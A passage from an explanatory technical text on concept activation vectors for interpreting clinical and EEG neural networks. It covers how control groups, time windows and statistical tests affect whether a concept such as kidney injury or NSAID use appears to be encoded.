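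A direction built from many such pairs would reflect every difference between the paired patients: the infection, the low blood pressure, the frequent tests and the drug, which can damage the kidneys. Because the inputs mark when each measurement took place, the classifier could separate the groups well by how closely staff monitored the patients, without any information about infection.

The problem is confounding by indication. Doctors give a treatment because a patient is ill, so treated patients differ from untreated ones even before treatment starts. Treated patients can also start out healthier than the controls. For example, doctors tend to avoid NSAIDs in patients with weak kidneys, so this may be true of patients who received an NSAID.

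Matching on blood pressure and laboratory results from the hours before the drug would partly help. But infection itself lowers blood pressure, so matching on blood pressure also removes part of the concept along with the confound. Mincu and colleagues mention an alternative, propensity score matching, which estimates each patient's probability of receiving the drug from the recorded variables and matches patients with similar probabilities. This cannot account for anything outside the record, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looked unwell. They also suggest using a model to generate counterfactual records in which only the concept changes, but they expect this to be difficult with so many variables.

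A more practical check is to use several control groups. Patients who received cefazolin before surgery also had an antibiotic order, so comparing them with patients being treated for an infection largely removes the order from the direction, but introduces surgery as a confound. If the predicted risk rises along both this direction and the original one, neither the antibiotic order alone nor surgery alone is likely to explain the result.

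### Random, relative and matched controls

In the original method for images, the controls are random photographs. The equivalent for patient records would be random hours from random patients. Most of these patients would be less ill than patients with a serious condition, so the directions for infection, heart failure and internal bleeding would all share a large component for severe illness.

Taking more random controls makes the direction more stable, but the comparison is still between ill patients and typical ones. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the direction falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples.

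A relative CAV uses a specific contrasting group instead. Comparing infection with heart failure, for example, cancels what they have in common, including most of the general severity of illness. The result then describes only how the two conditions differ, so if both raise the predicted risk equally, a step along the relative direction may have no effect.

Matching makes the concept patients and control patients similar on a list of variables, and an analyst can combine it with either approach. The NSAID direction is both relative and matched, because its controls all have AKI and resemble the concept patients on the five variables.

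### An EEG study with random and relative controls

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024) tested the same concepts with both random and relative controls in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*. Their network classifies a recording as normal or abnormal from 60 seconds of EEG. They trained it on 2,717 recordings from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, and it classified 85.1% of 276 test recordings correctly.

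They defined concepts in four ways:

- **Annotated events.** Specialists had marked six types of event in other Temple recordings. Three are signs of disease: spikes and sharp waves, and two types of periodic discharge. The others are eye movements, artefacts and background activity, which can occur in anyone. An epileptologist also marked four of the six types in recordings of 45 patients at a hospital in Aachen.
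- **Filtered signals.** The researchers filtered real EEGs so that only one of five frequency bands remained. The slowest is delta, at 1 to 3 cycles per second, followed by theta (4 to 7), alpha (8 to 13), beta (14 to 30) and gamma (anything faster).
- **Synthetic waves.** They generated sine waves at a random frequency within each band and varied them with noise and distortions.
- **Metadata.** They grouped recordings by the patient's sex and by age, with one group of 60 and over and another of 30 and under.

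The random controls were the first minutes of recordings from people who did not appear in the network's dataset. Each set had 75 samples, and the researchers used a third of them to check the classifier. They drew the sets 100 times and averaged the TCAV scores for the "abnormal" class. They then used a t-test to compare each concept's scores with those of its controls at each of the network's last four layers. The relative controls for a concept were the other concepts in the same experiment.

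| Concept | Random controls | Relative controls |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes and periodic discharges (Temple) | Significant at all four layers | Significant at all four layers |
| Eye movement, artefacts, background (Temple) | A few high scores, in the final layers | Eye movement and artefacts significant at one layer |
| Spikes and sharp waves (Aachen) | Consistently high | Similar |
| Eye movement (Aachen) | Low overall | Relevant at three of four layers |
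| Theta waves | Significant | Significant at all four layers |
| Delta waves | Significant | Not significant |
| Alpha, beta and gamma waves | Not significant | High at some layers |
| Sex | Not significant | Not tested |
| Age | Older: significant at earlier layers; younger: high at the last layer | Not tested |

The results for signs of disease are what a neurologist would expect, and the choice of controls hardly affected them. They remained significant with relative controls, where the classifier compared events with other events. This answers the objection that, with random controls, the classifier might have detected how long the samples were. The event samples were only as long as the event, but the random controls lasted a minute, and the network averages every recording down to the same length.

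The choice of controls did change the results for the frequency bands. With random controls, delta waves appeared to influence the network and alpha, beta and gamma waves did not. With relative controls, delta waves lost their significance and the other three gained high scores at some layers. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose the analyst uses the difference of means and groups of equal size. With five bands, the direction for band $k$ is

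$$m_k - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \neq k} m_j = \frac{5}{4}(m_k - \bar m)$$

where $m_k$ is the band's mean activation vector and $\bar m$ is the average over all five. These directions add up to zero, so for any one recording they cannot all raise the output. If some bands score high, others must score low. Brenner and colleagues used classifiers instead of differences of means, so the rule holds only approximately for them, but a relative score for delta waves still depends on which other bands the analyst included.

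The linear classifiers for sex and age performed close to chance, so Brenner and colleagues left these concepts out of the relative comparison. The age results with random controls are hard to interpret. Older people were slightly more common in the training data, which might have affected the network, but a direction from a classifier that can barely separate the groups is largely noise. The researchers recommend first testing whether the classifier beats chance.

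Averaging over 100 draws does not remove this noise, because the pools were small. There were only 79 recordings of young people and 80 samples of spikes and sharp waves at each hospital. Any two draws of 75 from a pool of 80 share at least 70 samples. An accidental feature of the pool therefore appears in nearly every draw, and a t-test that treats the 100 scores as independent will overstate the evidence.

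### Manipulating the direction through the controls

Schnoor and colleagues examined the worst case, in which someone wants to produce a misleading explanation. They argue that the choice of non-concept examples is rather arbitrary and that earlier work has largely overlooked its effect. They demonstrate the problem on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

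An optimisation altered the concept direction so that, for each of three classes, as many examples as possible had a conceptual sensitivity of a chosen sign. Two different choices of signs produced visibly different distributions of sensitivity at the same layer of the same network. The TCAV score also changed, because it depends on how many sensitivities are positive.

The algebra shows why the controls offer this much freedom. To obtain any desired direction $u$ from a fixed concept group, it is enough to find controls with the mean

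$$\bar a_r = \bar a_c - c\,u$$

for some positive number $c$. The shock patients at the start of this section had this effect by accident.

However, Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate the manipulation on activations and do not show that it would work with a plausible set of real photographs. They also give no success rate. With patient records, a manipulator could use only the activations of patients in the database, whose averages may not reach the required point. But the validation set in the AKI study has more than 4,000 admissions or patients, so a manipulator would have many possible sets of 80 controls to choose from. A reader can detect the manipulation only if the paper describes the selection rule in enough detail to repeat it.

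### Adjusting the groups until a concept appears

An honest analyst can reach a misleading result in a similar way. Suppose the first infection direction does not separate the groups. The analyst may reasonably suspect that the drug list was too broad and remove the tuberculosis drugs, then try a later stage of AKI, another matching variable or a different layer. Each change has a medical justification, but the analyst stops when the result looks right. Mincu and colleagues warn that a user might keep tuning "until a concept surfaces".

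The number of attempts grows quickly. For AKI alone, the supplement reports twelve classifiers, using four ways of building the direction at each of three layers. If twelve independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 46%. The true figure would be lower because the classifiers share patients and are not independent. However, the analyst may also have tried and abandoned other drug lists and cohort rules, which a published result would usually omit.

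The study by Mincu and colleagues contains a mild example of this problem. They compared the AKI classifiers on test patients, selected the version that worked best over the whole stay, and then reported its further results on test patients too. They handled antibiotics better by keeping the settings from the earlier concepts instead of searching again.

Analysts can reduce the problem by writing down the cohort rules before they see any results and by setting aside some patients for a single final test. They can also run the same procedure on a drug with no known connection to the kidneys. If that drug also appears to raise the predicted risk, the procedure is probably detecting how ill the patients are.

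Mincu and colleagues propose testing only concepts that a doctor could act on, such as dehydration. A short list leaves less room for searching, but doctors will list only what they already suspect. If the network relies on something nobody has thought of, such as which ward a patient is on, none of the chosen patient groups will reveal it.

### Finding concepts without chosen groups

Some recent methods don't require choosing patient groups because they search the activations for recurring patterns. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies one to hospital records. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. The dictionary in this paper has 1,280 patterns, each combining a small number of clinical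 variables with up to four stretches of time. A separate component selects the patterns that matter for a given patient's prediction.

The method was tested on five networks that predict death, readmission or a long stay from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. It found a pattern of rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output, without anyone having to choose patients with acute kidney injury or controls. A language model labelled this pattern "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output). The odds of death were about five times higher for patients in whom it was active.

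They also compared it with a simpler method, closer to concept activation vectors, that sorts the activations into 50 clusters and uses the centre of each as a concept direction. To test both, they replaced the readings that each method ranked as most important with the patient's nearest other reading of the same quantity. The predicted probability changed more for the autoencoder's choices on four of the five networks (by 0.086 against 0.046 on one of them). The clusters did slightly better on the fifth.

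With the autoencoder, someone still has to decide what each pattern means, but only after the analysis. Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the labels between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5 on average, although their agreement on individual labels was only fair. Some of the lower ratings went to labels that named a cause, such as heart failure as the reason for shock, when the variables could not distinguish it from other causes. When the patterns were used to explain individual predictions, the explanations were clearly better than ones based on a ranking of inputs only if they included the labels.

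The autoencoder's patterns can also be confounded, because it records what occurs together, just as a classifier uses whatever separates its two groups. For example, a pattern for severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, includes a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues suggest that diabetic patients may arrive with worse acidosis, but they cannot tell whether the connection is real or an accident of the data.

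The patterns are also not fully reproducible. Across training runs with different random starting values, 77% of the matched patterns shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% by chance. But the correlation between how strongly matched patterns were active in the same patients was only 0.41. The design also favors patterns that use variables from a single organ system, which explains some of their apparent medical order.

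*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) groups activations into concepts and determines the number of concepts from the data. It can show a concept as a range of frequencies, which would suit EEGs, but its main tests use synthetic signals and vibrations from faulty machine bearings. It works only for convolutional networks, so it would not apply to the recurrent AKI model. The random starting value accounted for 70% of the variance in how well the concepts matched the known patterns.

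These methods are best suited to suggesting concepts an analyst had not considered. They do not guarantee that any pattern corresponds to the concept a doctor asks about. To find out which of the 1,280 patterns, if any, represents infection, an analyst still has to identify patients who had an infection and compare them with patients who did not.

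## Turning a stretch of time into training examples

A photograph gives one activation vector per layer, but a hospital stay gives one for each hour, or 165 for the median stay in MIMIC-III. After choosing the patients, the analyst therefore has to choose hours, and no single hour is obviously the right one for a condition that develops gradually.

Mincu and colleagues mark a time window in each record, from hour $t_{\text{start}}$ to hour $t_{\text{end}}$, in which the concept should be visible. They compare three ways of turning this window into training examples for the linear classifier.

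### Three strategies

The end-point strategy uses only the activation vector at the end of the window, $a_{t_{\text{end}}}$, so each patient supplies one example. It assumes that the network's state at that hour represents everything that led up to it. This suits a recurrent network, whose state carries over from hour to hour, but the final state may no longer reflect an early sign of illness.

The window strategy treats the activation vectors from $t_{\text{start}}$ to $t_{\text{end}}$ as separate examples with the same label. It assumes that the concept is present in every hour of the window. In the hospital data, Mincu and colleagues sampled these hours at equal intervals. They mention ten hours per patient, but they drew 599 examples from the 24-hour windows of their 81 AKI patients and 317 from the 12-hour windows, about one hour in three. Sampling hours at random, or sampling only hours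 when the network had correctly predicted AKI, made no significant difference.

The difference strategy subtracts the activation vector at the start from the one at the end:

$$a_{t_{\text{end}}} - a_{t_{\text{start}}}$$

Each patient again supplies one example. This assumes that the concept is a change in the network's state, so a patient who was equally ill throughout the window would not show it.

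### An example with one patient

In an invented example, the creatinine of a patient on a ventilator doubles over 24 hours, from 1.0 to 2.0 milligrams per decilitre. Doctors grade AKI by the criteria of KDIGO, an international kidney-disease organisation. According to *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism*, stage 1 begins when creatinine reaches 1.5 times its baseline or rises by about 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, and stage 2 begins at twice the baseline. With a blood test every six hours, this patient has stage 1 AKI at hour 12 and stage 2 at hour 24.

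Suppose a layer has two units, one that follows creatinine and one that responds to the ventilator, though real units are rarely so easy to interpret.

| Hour | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Kidney unit | Ventilator unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The control patient has healthy kidneys and no ventilator, so both units stay at 0. The next table shows the difference-of-means direction for these two patients, using the five hours above for the window strategy. A direction that represented only the kidney injury would be $(1, 0)$.

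| Strategy | Mean of the AKI patient's examples | Cosine with the kidney direction |
|---|---|---|
| End point | (1.0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Window | (0.5, 1) | 0.45 |
| Difference | (1.0, 0) | 1 |

The ventilator contributes as much as the kidney injury to the end-point direction and twice as much to the window direction. This is because the early hours of the window, when creatinine was still low, halve the kidney unit's average but leave the ventilator unit's unchanged. One of the window examples is $(0, 1)$, from hour 0, when creatinine was normal. The classifier has to learn to label this vector "AKI", and only the ventilator unit could help it do so.

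The difference strategy removes anything that stays constant within a patient, much as a doctor compares creatinine with the patient's own baseline. It doesn't remove a confound that changes during the window. For example, if the staff had started the ventilator at hour 20, the difference would be $(1, 1)$.

Subtracting also adds noise. If the activations at the two hours have independent noise, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$. The difference strategy therefore works well when patients differ a lot from one another but each is fairly steady over time, and poorly in the opposite case.

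### The synthetic data

Nobody knows the exact hour a hospital patient's kidney injury began, so Mincu and colleagues also tested the strategies on artificial data in which they set the onset themselves. They generated 10,000 series, each with 100 time steps and ten numerical features of random noise. Each of two concepts affects its own five features and has a 50% chance of appearing in any series. If a concept appears, a sine wave of fixed frequency and amplitude is added to its features from a randomly chosen step, the change point, until the end of the series.

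Each concept also has its own label, which switches from 0 to 1 at the change point. An LSTM with three layers of 64 units learned to predict both labels at every step. It was smaller than the AKI model but had the same overall design. On 1,000 test series, it reached an accuracy of 95.3%, a ROC AUC of 0.927 and an AUPRC of 0.851.

For each concept, the time window ran from the change point to 25 steps later. Mincu and colleagues built each direction from 100 series, using only series on which the network was at least 80% accurate. This cutoff keeps the network's mistakes from obscuring a comparison of the strategies, but it makes the test easier than one on hospital patients, for whom the predictions are often wrong.

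They fitted each classifier on 100 random resamples of the data and tested it on the examples outside each resample. The table gives the average balanced accuracy and ROC AUC on those examples. "Not significant" means the scores were not reliably higher than those from shuffled labels, after correcting for the number of tests.

| Concept and layer | End point | Window | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
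| Concept 1, first layer | 93.5%, 0.983 | 89.0%, 0.959 | 71.4%, 0.803 |
| Concept 1, second layer | 94.3%, 0.996 | 89.1%, 0.961 | 73.0%, 0.834 (not significant) |
| Concept 1, third layer | 95.5%, 0.995 | 91.6%, 0.973 | 76.4%, 0.865 |
| Concept 2, first layer | 85.3%, 0.934 | 91.8%, 0.971 | 70.0%, 0.791 |
| Concept 2, second layer | 89.9%, 0.962 | 91.2%, 0.971 | 72.3%, 0.793 (not significant) |
| Concept 2, third layer | 92.2%, 0.971 | 92.9%, 0.975 | 74.2%, 0.832 (not significant) |

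The end-point strategy did best for one concept and the window strategy for the other. The two concepts follow the same design, so this difference is probably due more to chance in the choice of series, or in the network's training, than to any real advantage.

The difference strategy was clearly the worst. The paper's main text states that every strategy gave significant directions for both concepts, but the supplement marks three of the six difference directions as not significant. All three had higher accuracy than two of the directions that passed, so significance does not depend on accuracy alone.

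Extra noise explains part of the difference strategy's lower accuracy. If the activations followed normal distributions, doubling their variance would lower the end-point strategy's average accuracy of 92% to about 84%. The difference strategy averaged 73%, so this noise explains less than half of the drop. The synthetic data are also a poor test of the strategy's strength, because all the series come from the same random process and lack the lasting differences in age, illness or treatment that subtraction would remove from patient records.

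### The AKI concept

The difference strategy performed much better on the hospital data, which do contain such differences. The table shows the balanced accuracy and ROC AUC on held-out examples for the 81 AKI patients and their 80 controls.

| Strategy | Concept and control examples | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End point | 81 and 80 | 91.2%, 0.966 | 87.0%, 0.961 | 80.8%, 0.923 |
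| Window, last 12 hours | 317 and 306 | 87.0%, 0.946 | 80.2%, 0.900 | 75.6%, 0.879 |
| Window, last 24 hours | 599 and 572 | 88.5%, 0.950 | 82.0%, 0.897 | 76.2%, 0.870 |
| Difference | 81 and 80 | 90.0%, 0.957 | 85.2%, 0.950 | 75.0%, 0.890 |

All twelve directions were significant. The end-point strategy scored highest in every layer, but the difference strategy was only about three percentage points less accurate on average, compared with 19 points in the synthetic data. The window strategy had several times as many examples and still scored lower. Its task is harder because it also includes hours when creatinine had barely begun to rise, and several hours from one patient are less informative than the same number from different patients.

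It is unclear which change the difference strategy measured. According to the text, the analysts subtracted the activation at admission, but the supplement's table labels the strategy "AKI - 12h", which implies that they subtracted the activation 12 hours before AKI. For the invented patient, the change in the kidney unit would be 0.5 over those 12 hours, compared with 1.0 since admission. A difference from admission would also include the effects of anything else that happened during the stay, such as an operation or a new infection.

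The scores fall from the first layer to the third, while in the synthetic data they mostly rise. One possible reason is that the synthetic network is trained to detect whether the concept is present now, so its last layer should represent exactly that. The last layer of the AKI model instead represents the risk of any stage of AKI over the next 48 hours. A patient who has already reached stage 2 and one who is about to reach stage 1 may look much the same at that layer, even if the first layer still distinguishes them.

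### Testing the directions at other hours

High accuracy at the end of the window does not show that a direction works at other hours, so Mincu and colleagues then tested the classifiers at every time step on further series that they had not used to build the directions.

On 500 synthetic series, the end-point directions were 83% to 93% accurate, the window directions 87% to 91%, and the difference directions 76% to 84%. The difference directions were more accurate here than on the held-out examples. The paper does not make clear whether the classifier received single activations here instead of differences. If it did, the lower noise could explain the improvement. Each concept is present in only about a quarter of all steps, but the supplement describes these scores as balanced accuracies, so a classifier could not have reached them by always predicting "absent".

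The classifiers still performed well on hospital patients at the hours that matched their training, such as the hour of AKI for the end-point strategy. When Mincu and colleagues included all hours, accuracy on the concept patients fell to about 30% for the end-point strategy and 40% for the difference strategy. Accuracy stayed higher with the window directions, and the one from the last 24 hours performed best, so they used it for the rest of their AKI analysis.

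They found a similar pattern for NSAIDs. The window directions were between 55% and 65% accurate for both concept patients and controls, and the difference strategy gave unstable results. They did not build an end-point direction for this concept because both groups have AKI at the end of the window.

Mincu and colleagues conclude that the window strategy consistently generalises better across time in both kinds of data, but the synthetic results do not support this. For both concepts, the end-point directions in the second and third layers were slightly more accurate than the window directions over all time steps. The conclusion therefore depends on the hospital data, where the fall to 30% has more than one explanation.

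### Two readings of the fall

Mincu and colleagues suggest that the end-point and difference strategies overfit to the hours used in training. If so, the classifier learned to detect the moment of diagnosis instead of the kidney injury. Around that moment, a high creatinine result enters the record, doctors order more tests, and they may stop some drugs. A classifier that relied on these events would recognise the invented patient at hour 24 but miss the same patient at hour 18, when the injury was nearly as severe.

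They also mention that hours outside the window may not carry the same signals. The kidney injury might not have begun, in which case the classifier correctly rejected those hours and the labels were wrong.

The second reading must be at least partly correct. They labelled every hour of a concept patient's series "AKI", even though the cohort rule requires these patients to have had normal kidney function earlier in the admission. Suppose a patient has kidney injury only in the last 30 hours of a 100-hour record. A classifier that detected AKI perfectly would label 30 hours "AKI" and 70 hours "control". Those 70 would count as errors, so its measured accuracy would be 30%.

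The 30% is the share of concept patients' hours that the classifier labels "AKI", so on its own it does not show that the classifier is worse than guessing. If the classifier also labelled 90% of control hours correctly, its balanced accuracy would be 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

More importantly, the test can favour the wrong direction. A classifier that detected only the ventilator would label all 100 hours of a ventilated concept patient "AKI" and score 100%. In the two-unit example, the window strategy gave the ventilator the most weight. Its better performance over all hours could therefore mean that it captured either a more general form of kidney injury or a lasting difference between the two groups of patients. Matching removes some of these differences, but the patients were not matched on ventilator use.

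However, there is a reasonable argument for the window strategy. The network's training labels are positive for the 48 hours before AKI, so a good model should already represent the approaching injury 24 hours before the diagnosis. If the concept is defined as "AKI is coming", the concept label would then be correct throughout a 24-hour window, though still wrong for a healthy hour five days earlier.

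### Why only the synthetic data can separate the readings

In the synthetic data, each step is labelled separately, with a 1 only from the change point onwards. To score well, a classifier has to reject earlier steps and recognise the concept whether 5 or 40 steps have passed since the change point. A classifier that had learned only the end of the window would score badly. The end-point directions scored between 83% and 93%, so they had captured something that lasted beyond the end of the window.

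Change points here are spread evenly over the series, so a concept is present, on average, in half the steps of a series that contains it. If every step of such a series were labeled 1, as in the hospital test, a perfect classifier would be only about 50% accurate on these series.

These results don't rule out the first problem for the AKI directions, because it cannot arise in the synthetic data. Nothing special happens 25 steps after the change point, so a classifier has no moment of diagnosis to learn. Mincu and colleagues caution that the good results may come from the simplicity of the data. Their software can also generate binary features, and a more demanding test would add one that switches on briefly at the end of the window, like a new laboratory order. If the end-point strategy then failed at other steps where the concept was present, the first reading would become much more plausible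 for the hospital data.

For hospital patients, the analyst could try to correct the labels with each hour's creatinine results, but creatinine rises only after the damage has occurred. *Identification of Endothelial Cell Protein C Receptor by Urinary Proteomics* puts the delay at 48 to 72 hours. The delay varies with the cause. *Biomarkers in Contrast-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* reports that after injury from the contrast dye used in some scans, creatinine starts to rise within 24 hours in 80% of cases and usually peaks after two to five days. The invented patient's kidneys may therefore already have been damaged at hour 0, when creatinine was normal. If the classifier labelled that hour "AKI", the analyst could not tell whether the label was a mistake or an early detection of the injury.

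KDIGO's criteria include urine output, which can reveal some cases sooner, but Mincu and colleagues used only creatinine. According to KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page, a 2026 draft of the guideline adds structural biomarkers, which indicate damage to the kidney itself, to allow earlier diagnosis. Tests for these biomarkers could eventually give researchers better onset times, but records from 2001 to 2012 are unlikely to include them.

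### A finer test across time

Neuroscientists have a more detailed way to test a classifier at different times. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, describe how to train a separate classifier at each moment of a brain recording and test it at every other moment. The results form a grid, with one row for each training time and one column for each test time. If the brain's representation stays stable, every classifier works at every time and the high scores fill a square. If the representation keeps changing, each classifier works only near its own training time and the high scores lie along the diagonal.

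In experiments with sounds, classifiers could detect the brain's response to an unexpected sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds afterwards. Each classifier worked only near the moment it was trained on, which implies a sequence of different patterns. A later response to an unexpected melody gave a square when accuracy was plotted by training time and testing time, because classifiers trained at one moment also worked at the others. This implies a single sustained pattern.

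The same grid for AKI would have rows and columns for the hours before and after diagnosis. The all-hours test averages a single row over all its columns, which hides the most useful information, the hours at which the classifier fails. If the end-point classifier failed only several days before the diagnosis, the injury had probably not begun. If it also failed six hours before or after the diagnosis, when creatinine was already high, it had probably learned to recognize the moment of diagnosis rather than the injury. Mincu and colleagues would have needed only the accuracy at each hour, not new patients.

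King and Dehaene also recommend the ROC AUC over accuracy for such tests, because a classifier can put every example in the same category when applied to a new time. Suppose activations drift along the AKI direction in all patients during a hospital stay, as the network takes in more of the record. A cut-off that suits the hour of diagnosis would then be too high for the first day, and the classifier would label nearly everyone "control". Accuracy on concept patients would be very low even if they still scored higher than the controls at every hour. The ROC AUC at each hour would show that difference in scores, but Mincu and colleagues report only accuracies for the all-hours test.

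A low ROC AUC at some hour would not prove that the network represents AKI differently then. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* points out that this conclusion requires the noise to be stable over time. The activations in a hospital model vary with everything else in the patients' records, and this variation may be larger on some days than on others. An analyst can check by training a new classifier at that hour. If the new classifier separates the groups well and the old one does not, the representation has changed. If both fail, either the groups do not yet differ or the other variation hides the difference.

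## What accuracy and ROC AUC show about the model

When a classifier can tell infected patients from controls by their activations, it is natural to conclude that the network represents infection. The conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The classifier separates the two groups better than chance on examples left out of the fit.
2. The groups differ only in the concept.
3. The information that separates them comes from what the network learned, not from the classifier's own fitting or from raw inputs that any network would pass along.

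Mincu and colleagues call a concept "encoded" when the classifier performs significantly above chance, which requires only the first premise. But a reader who takes "the model encodes NSAID use" to mean that the network learned something about NSAIDs assumes all three premises.

### The bootstrap and permutation test

Mincu and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether the classifier performed better than chance. They drew a random sample from the available examples with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. A sample as large as the original set leaves out about 37% of the examples on average. They fitted the classifier to the sample and scored it on the examples left out, then repeated this 100 times and averaged the scores.

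A score also needs a standard of comparison, because a classifier with 200 weights can do slightly better than 50% by luck. For each of the 100 samples, they shuffled the concept and control labels ten times and fitted a new classifier each time. The 1,000 resulting scores show what the procedure produces when the labels mean nothing. If $k$ of $B$ shuffled classifiers score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

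$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

This version of the formula appears in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries about neural networks. Adding 1 keeps the p-value above zero. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffled classifiers matched the real one, the p-value would be 0.013.

Mincu and colleagues required a p-value below 0.05 for both balanced accuracy and ROC AUC. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) describe the same test and advise a correction when testing several concepts. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which would give a threshold of 0.0056 for the nine NSAID classifiers below. A test with 1,000 shuffles can reach that threshold, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.001, but a test with 100 shuffles cannot. Mincu and colleagues mention a correction for their synthetic data but not for the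 hospital data.

### Results for NSAIDs, antibiotics and sex

The table shows the average balanced accuracy and ROC AUC on the left-out examples. The "NSAID to AKI" window starts when the patient receives the drug, and the difference strategy subtracts the activation at that hour from the activation at the hour of AKI. The paper does not give the number of examples for antibiotics.

| Concept and strategy | Concept and control examples | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
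|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSAIDs, last 24 hours | 480 and 472 | 79.63%, 0.8802 | 66.47%, 0.7562 | 60.34%, 0.7059 |
| NSAIDs, NSAID to AKI | 503 and 470 | 82.93%, 0.9128 | 70.70%, 0.8149 | 65.70%, 0.7827 |
| NSAIDs, difference | 65 and 65 | 75.15%, 0.8371 | 72.15%, 0.8255 | 67.92%, 0.8443 |
| Antibiotics, last 24 hours | not given | 61.04%, 0.6891 | 64.77%, 0.7275 | 63.38%, 0.7325 |
| Sex, last 24 hours | 500 and 500 | 49.45%, 0.4909 | 50.34%, 0.5078 | 50.59%, 0.5128 |

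All the NSAID and antibiotics classifiers passed the permutation test. For antibiotics the p-values were below 0.001, so none of the 1,000 shuffled classifiers did as well as the real one.

None of the sex classifiers passed the significance test, but the paper gives two ranges for their scores. In the main text, balanced accuracy ran from 47.27% to 59.05% and ROC AUC from 0.4516 to 0.6190. The supplement's table, which covers three time windows at three layers, gives much narrower ranges of 48.88% to 51.95% for balanced accuracy and 0.4808 to 0.5232 for ROC AUC. The main text may include the difference strategy, which the table omits, or it may give the range over single bootstrap samples. The reason for the discrepancy matters because 59% is close to the 60% that counted as significant for NSAIDs in the third layer. With only one example per patient, the shuffled scores would spread more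 widely, and 59% could easily be due to chance.

### A significant result and a strong one

An antibiotics classifier has a ROC AUC of 0.7275 in the second layer, so its scores for the two groups overlap substantially even though its p-value is below 0.001. Schnoor and colleagues calculate a classifier's accuracy from the mean and variance of its scores in each group, assuming the scores are normally distributed. On an image network, this assumption closely matched the scores they observed.

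Suppose further that the two groups have the same variance, and let $d$ be the distance between their means in standard deviations. The difference between a random concept score and a random control score then has mean $d$ and variance 2, so the probability that it is positive is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The best cut-off lies halfway between the means, at a distance of $d/2$ from each, which gives

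$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

A ROC AUC of 0.7275 corresponds to a $d$ of 0.86 and an expected accuracy of about 67%. The measured accuracy was 64.77%. About one example in three is on the wrong side of the cut-off, and about 20% of controls score higher than the typical antibiotics patient.

Statistical significance depends on the number of examples as well as the separation. With 10,000 independent examples, a classifier with a ROC AUC of 0.52 would have an accuracy of 51.4%, yet the p-value would be about 0.002. An analyst should therefore report the p-value as evidence that a difference exists and the ROC AUC as a measure of its size.

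Comparing the two measures can also reveal a badly placed cut-off. For NSAIDs with the difference strategy, the third layer has a ROC AUC of 0.8443, which implies an accuracy of 76%, but the measured accuracy was 68%. The classifier ranks the patients well but puts the cut-off in the wrong place. This is plausible with only 65 patients in each group, since each bootstrap sample contains a different mixture of them.

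### Hours from the same patient

The window strategies take several hours from each patient, and these hours resemble one another. A patient with high blood pressure and a ventilator at noon usually still has both at one o'clock. If each patient supplies $m$ hours and the correlation between two hours of the same patient is $\rho$, then $n$ hours carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

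independent ones. The 24-hour AKI direction used 1,171 hours from 161 patients, or 7.3 per patient. Mincu and colleagues do not report the correlation, but with a value of 0.8 the 1,171 hours are worth about 195 independent examples, not many more than the number of patients. The 952 hours for NSAIDs would be worth about 157.

This affects the permutation test if the analyst shuffles the labels hour by hour. Shuffling breaks the link between hours of the same patient, so the shuffled scores vary as little as they would with 1,171 independent examples. Their standard deviation would be about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for 195 independent examples. An accuracy of 54% would have a p-value of 0.003 with the first standard deviation and 0.13 with the second. Giving all of a patient's hours the same new label when shuffling solves this. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does the equivalent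 for networks that read sequences of symbols, by exchanging the labels of whole sequences.

The bootstrap has a similar problem. If it draws hours instead of patients, nearly every left-out hour will come from a patient who also has hours in the training sample. With seven hours per patient, the chance that the other six are all left out too is about 0.3%. The classifier could then score well by recognising patients from the training sample. If an NSAID user has an unusual heart rhythm, the classifier could use it to label that patient's left-out hours correctly, even if the rhythm has nothing to do with NSAIDs.

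Mincu and colleagues do not say whether they resampled by patient or by hour. They describe the left-out data for the synthetic series as "held-out time steps" and report a separate test on "different patients", which suggests they resampled by hour. In the test on different patients, the NSAID window directions were only 55 to 65% accurate, compared with about 80% in the first layer here. That test also covered hours outside the window, so the change of patients may not be the reason for the drop.

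Two of the results reduce the concern. With the difference strategy, each patient supplies one example, so resampling by example is the same as resampling by patient, and the NSAID classifiers still passed the test at every layer. The classifier for sex scored only about 50%. A patient's sex is the same at every hour, so a classifier that recognised individual patients should have predicted it well. It is therefore unlikely that recognising patients raised the other scores by much. This argument assumes that the 500 hours in each group came from far fewer than 500 patients. Mincu and colleagues aimed for about ten hours per patient but do not give the number of patients for sex.

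The antibiotics result is more open to doubt because the analysts used only the window strategy for it. Repeating the fit with one random hour per patient would show whether the result depends on that strategy.

### Groups that differ in more than the concept

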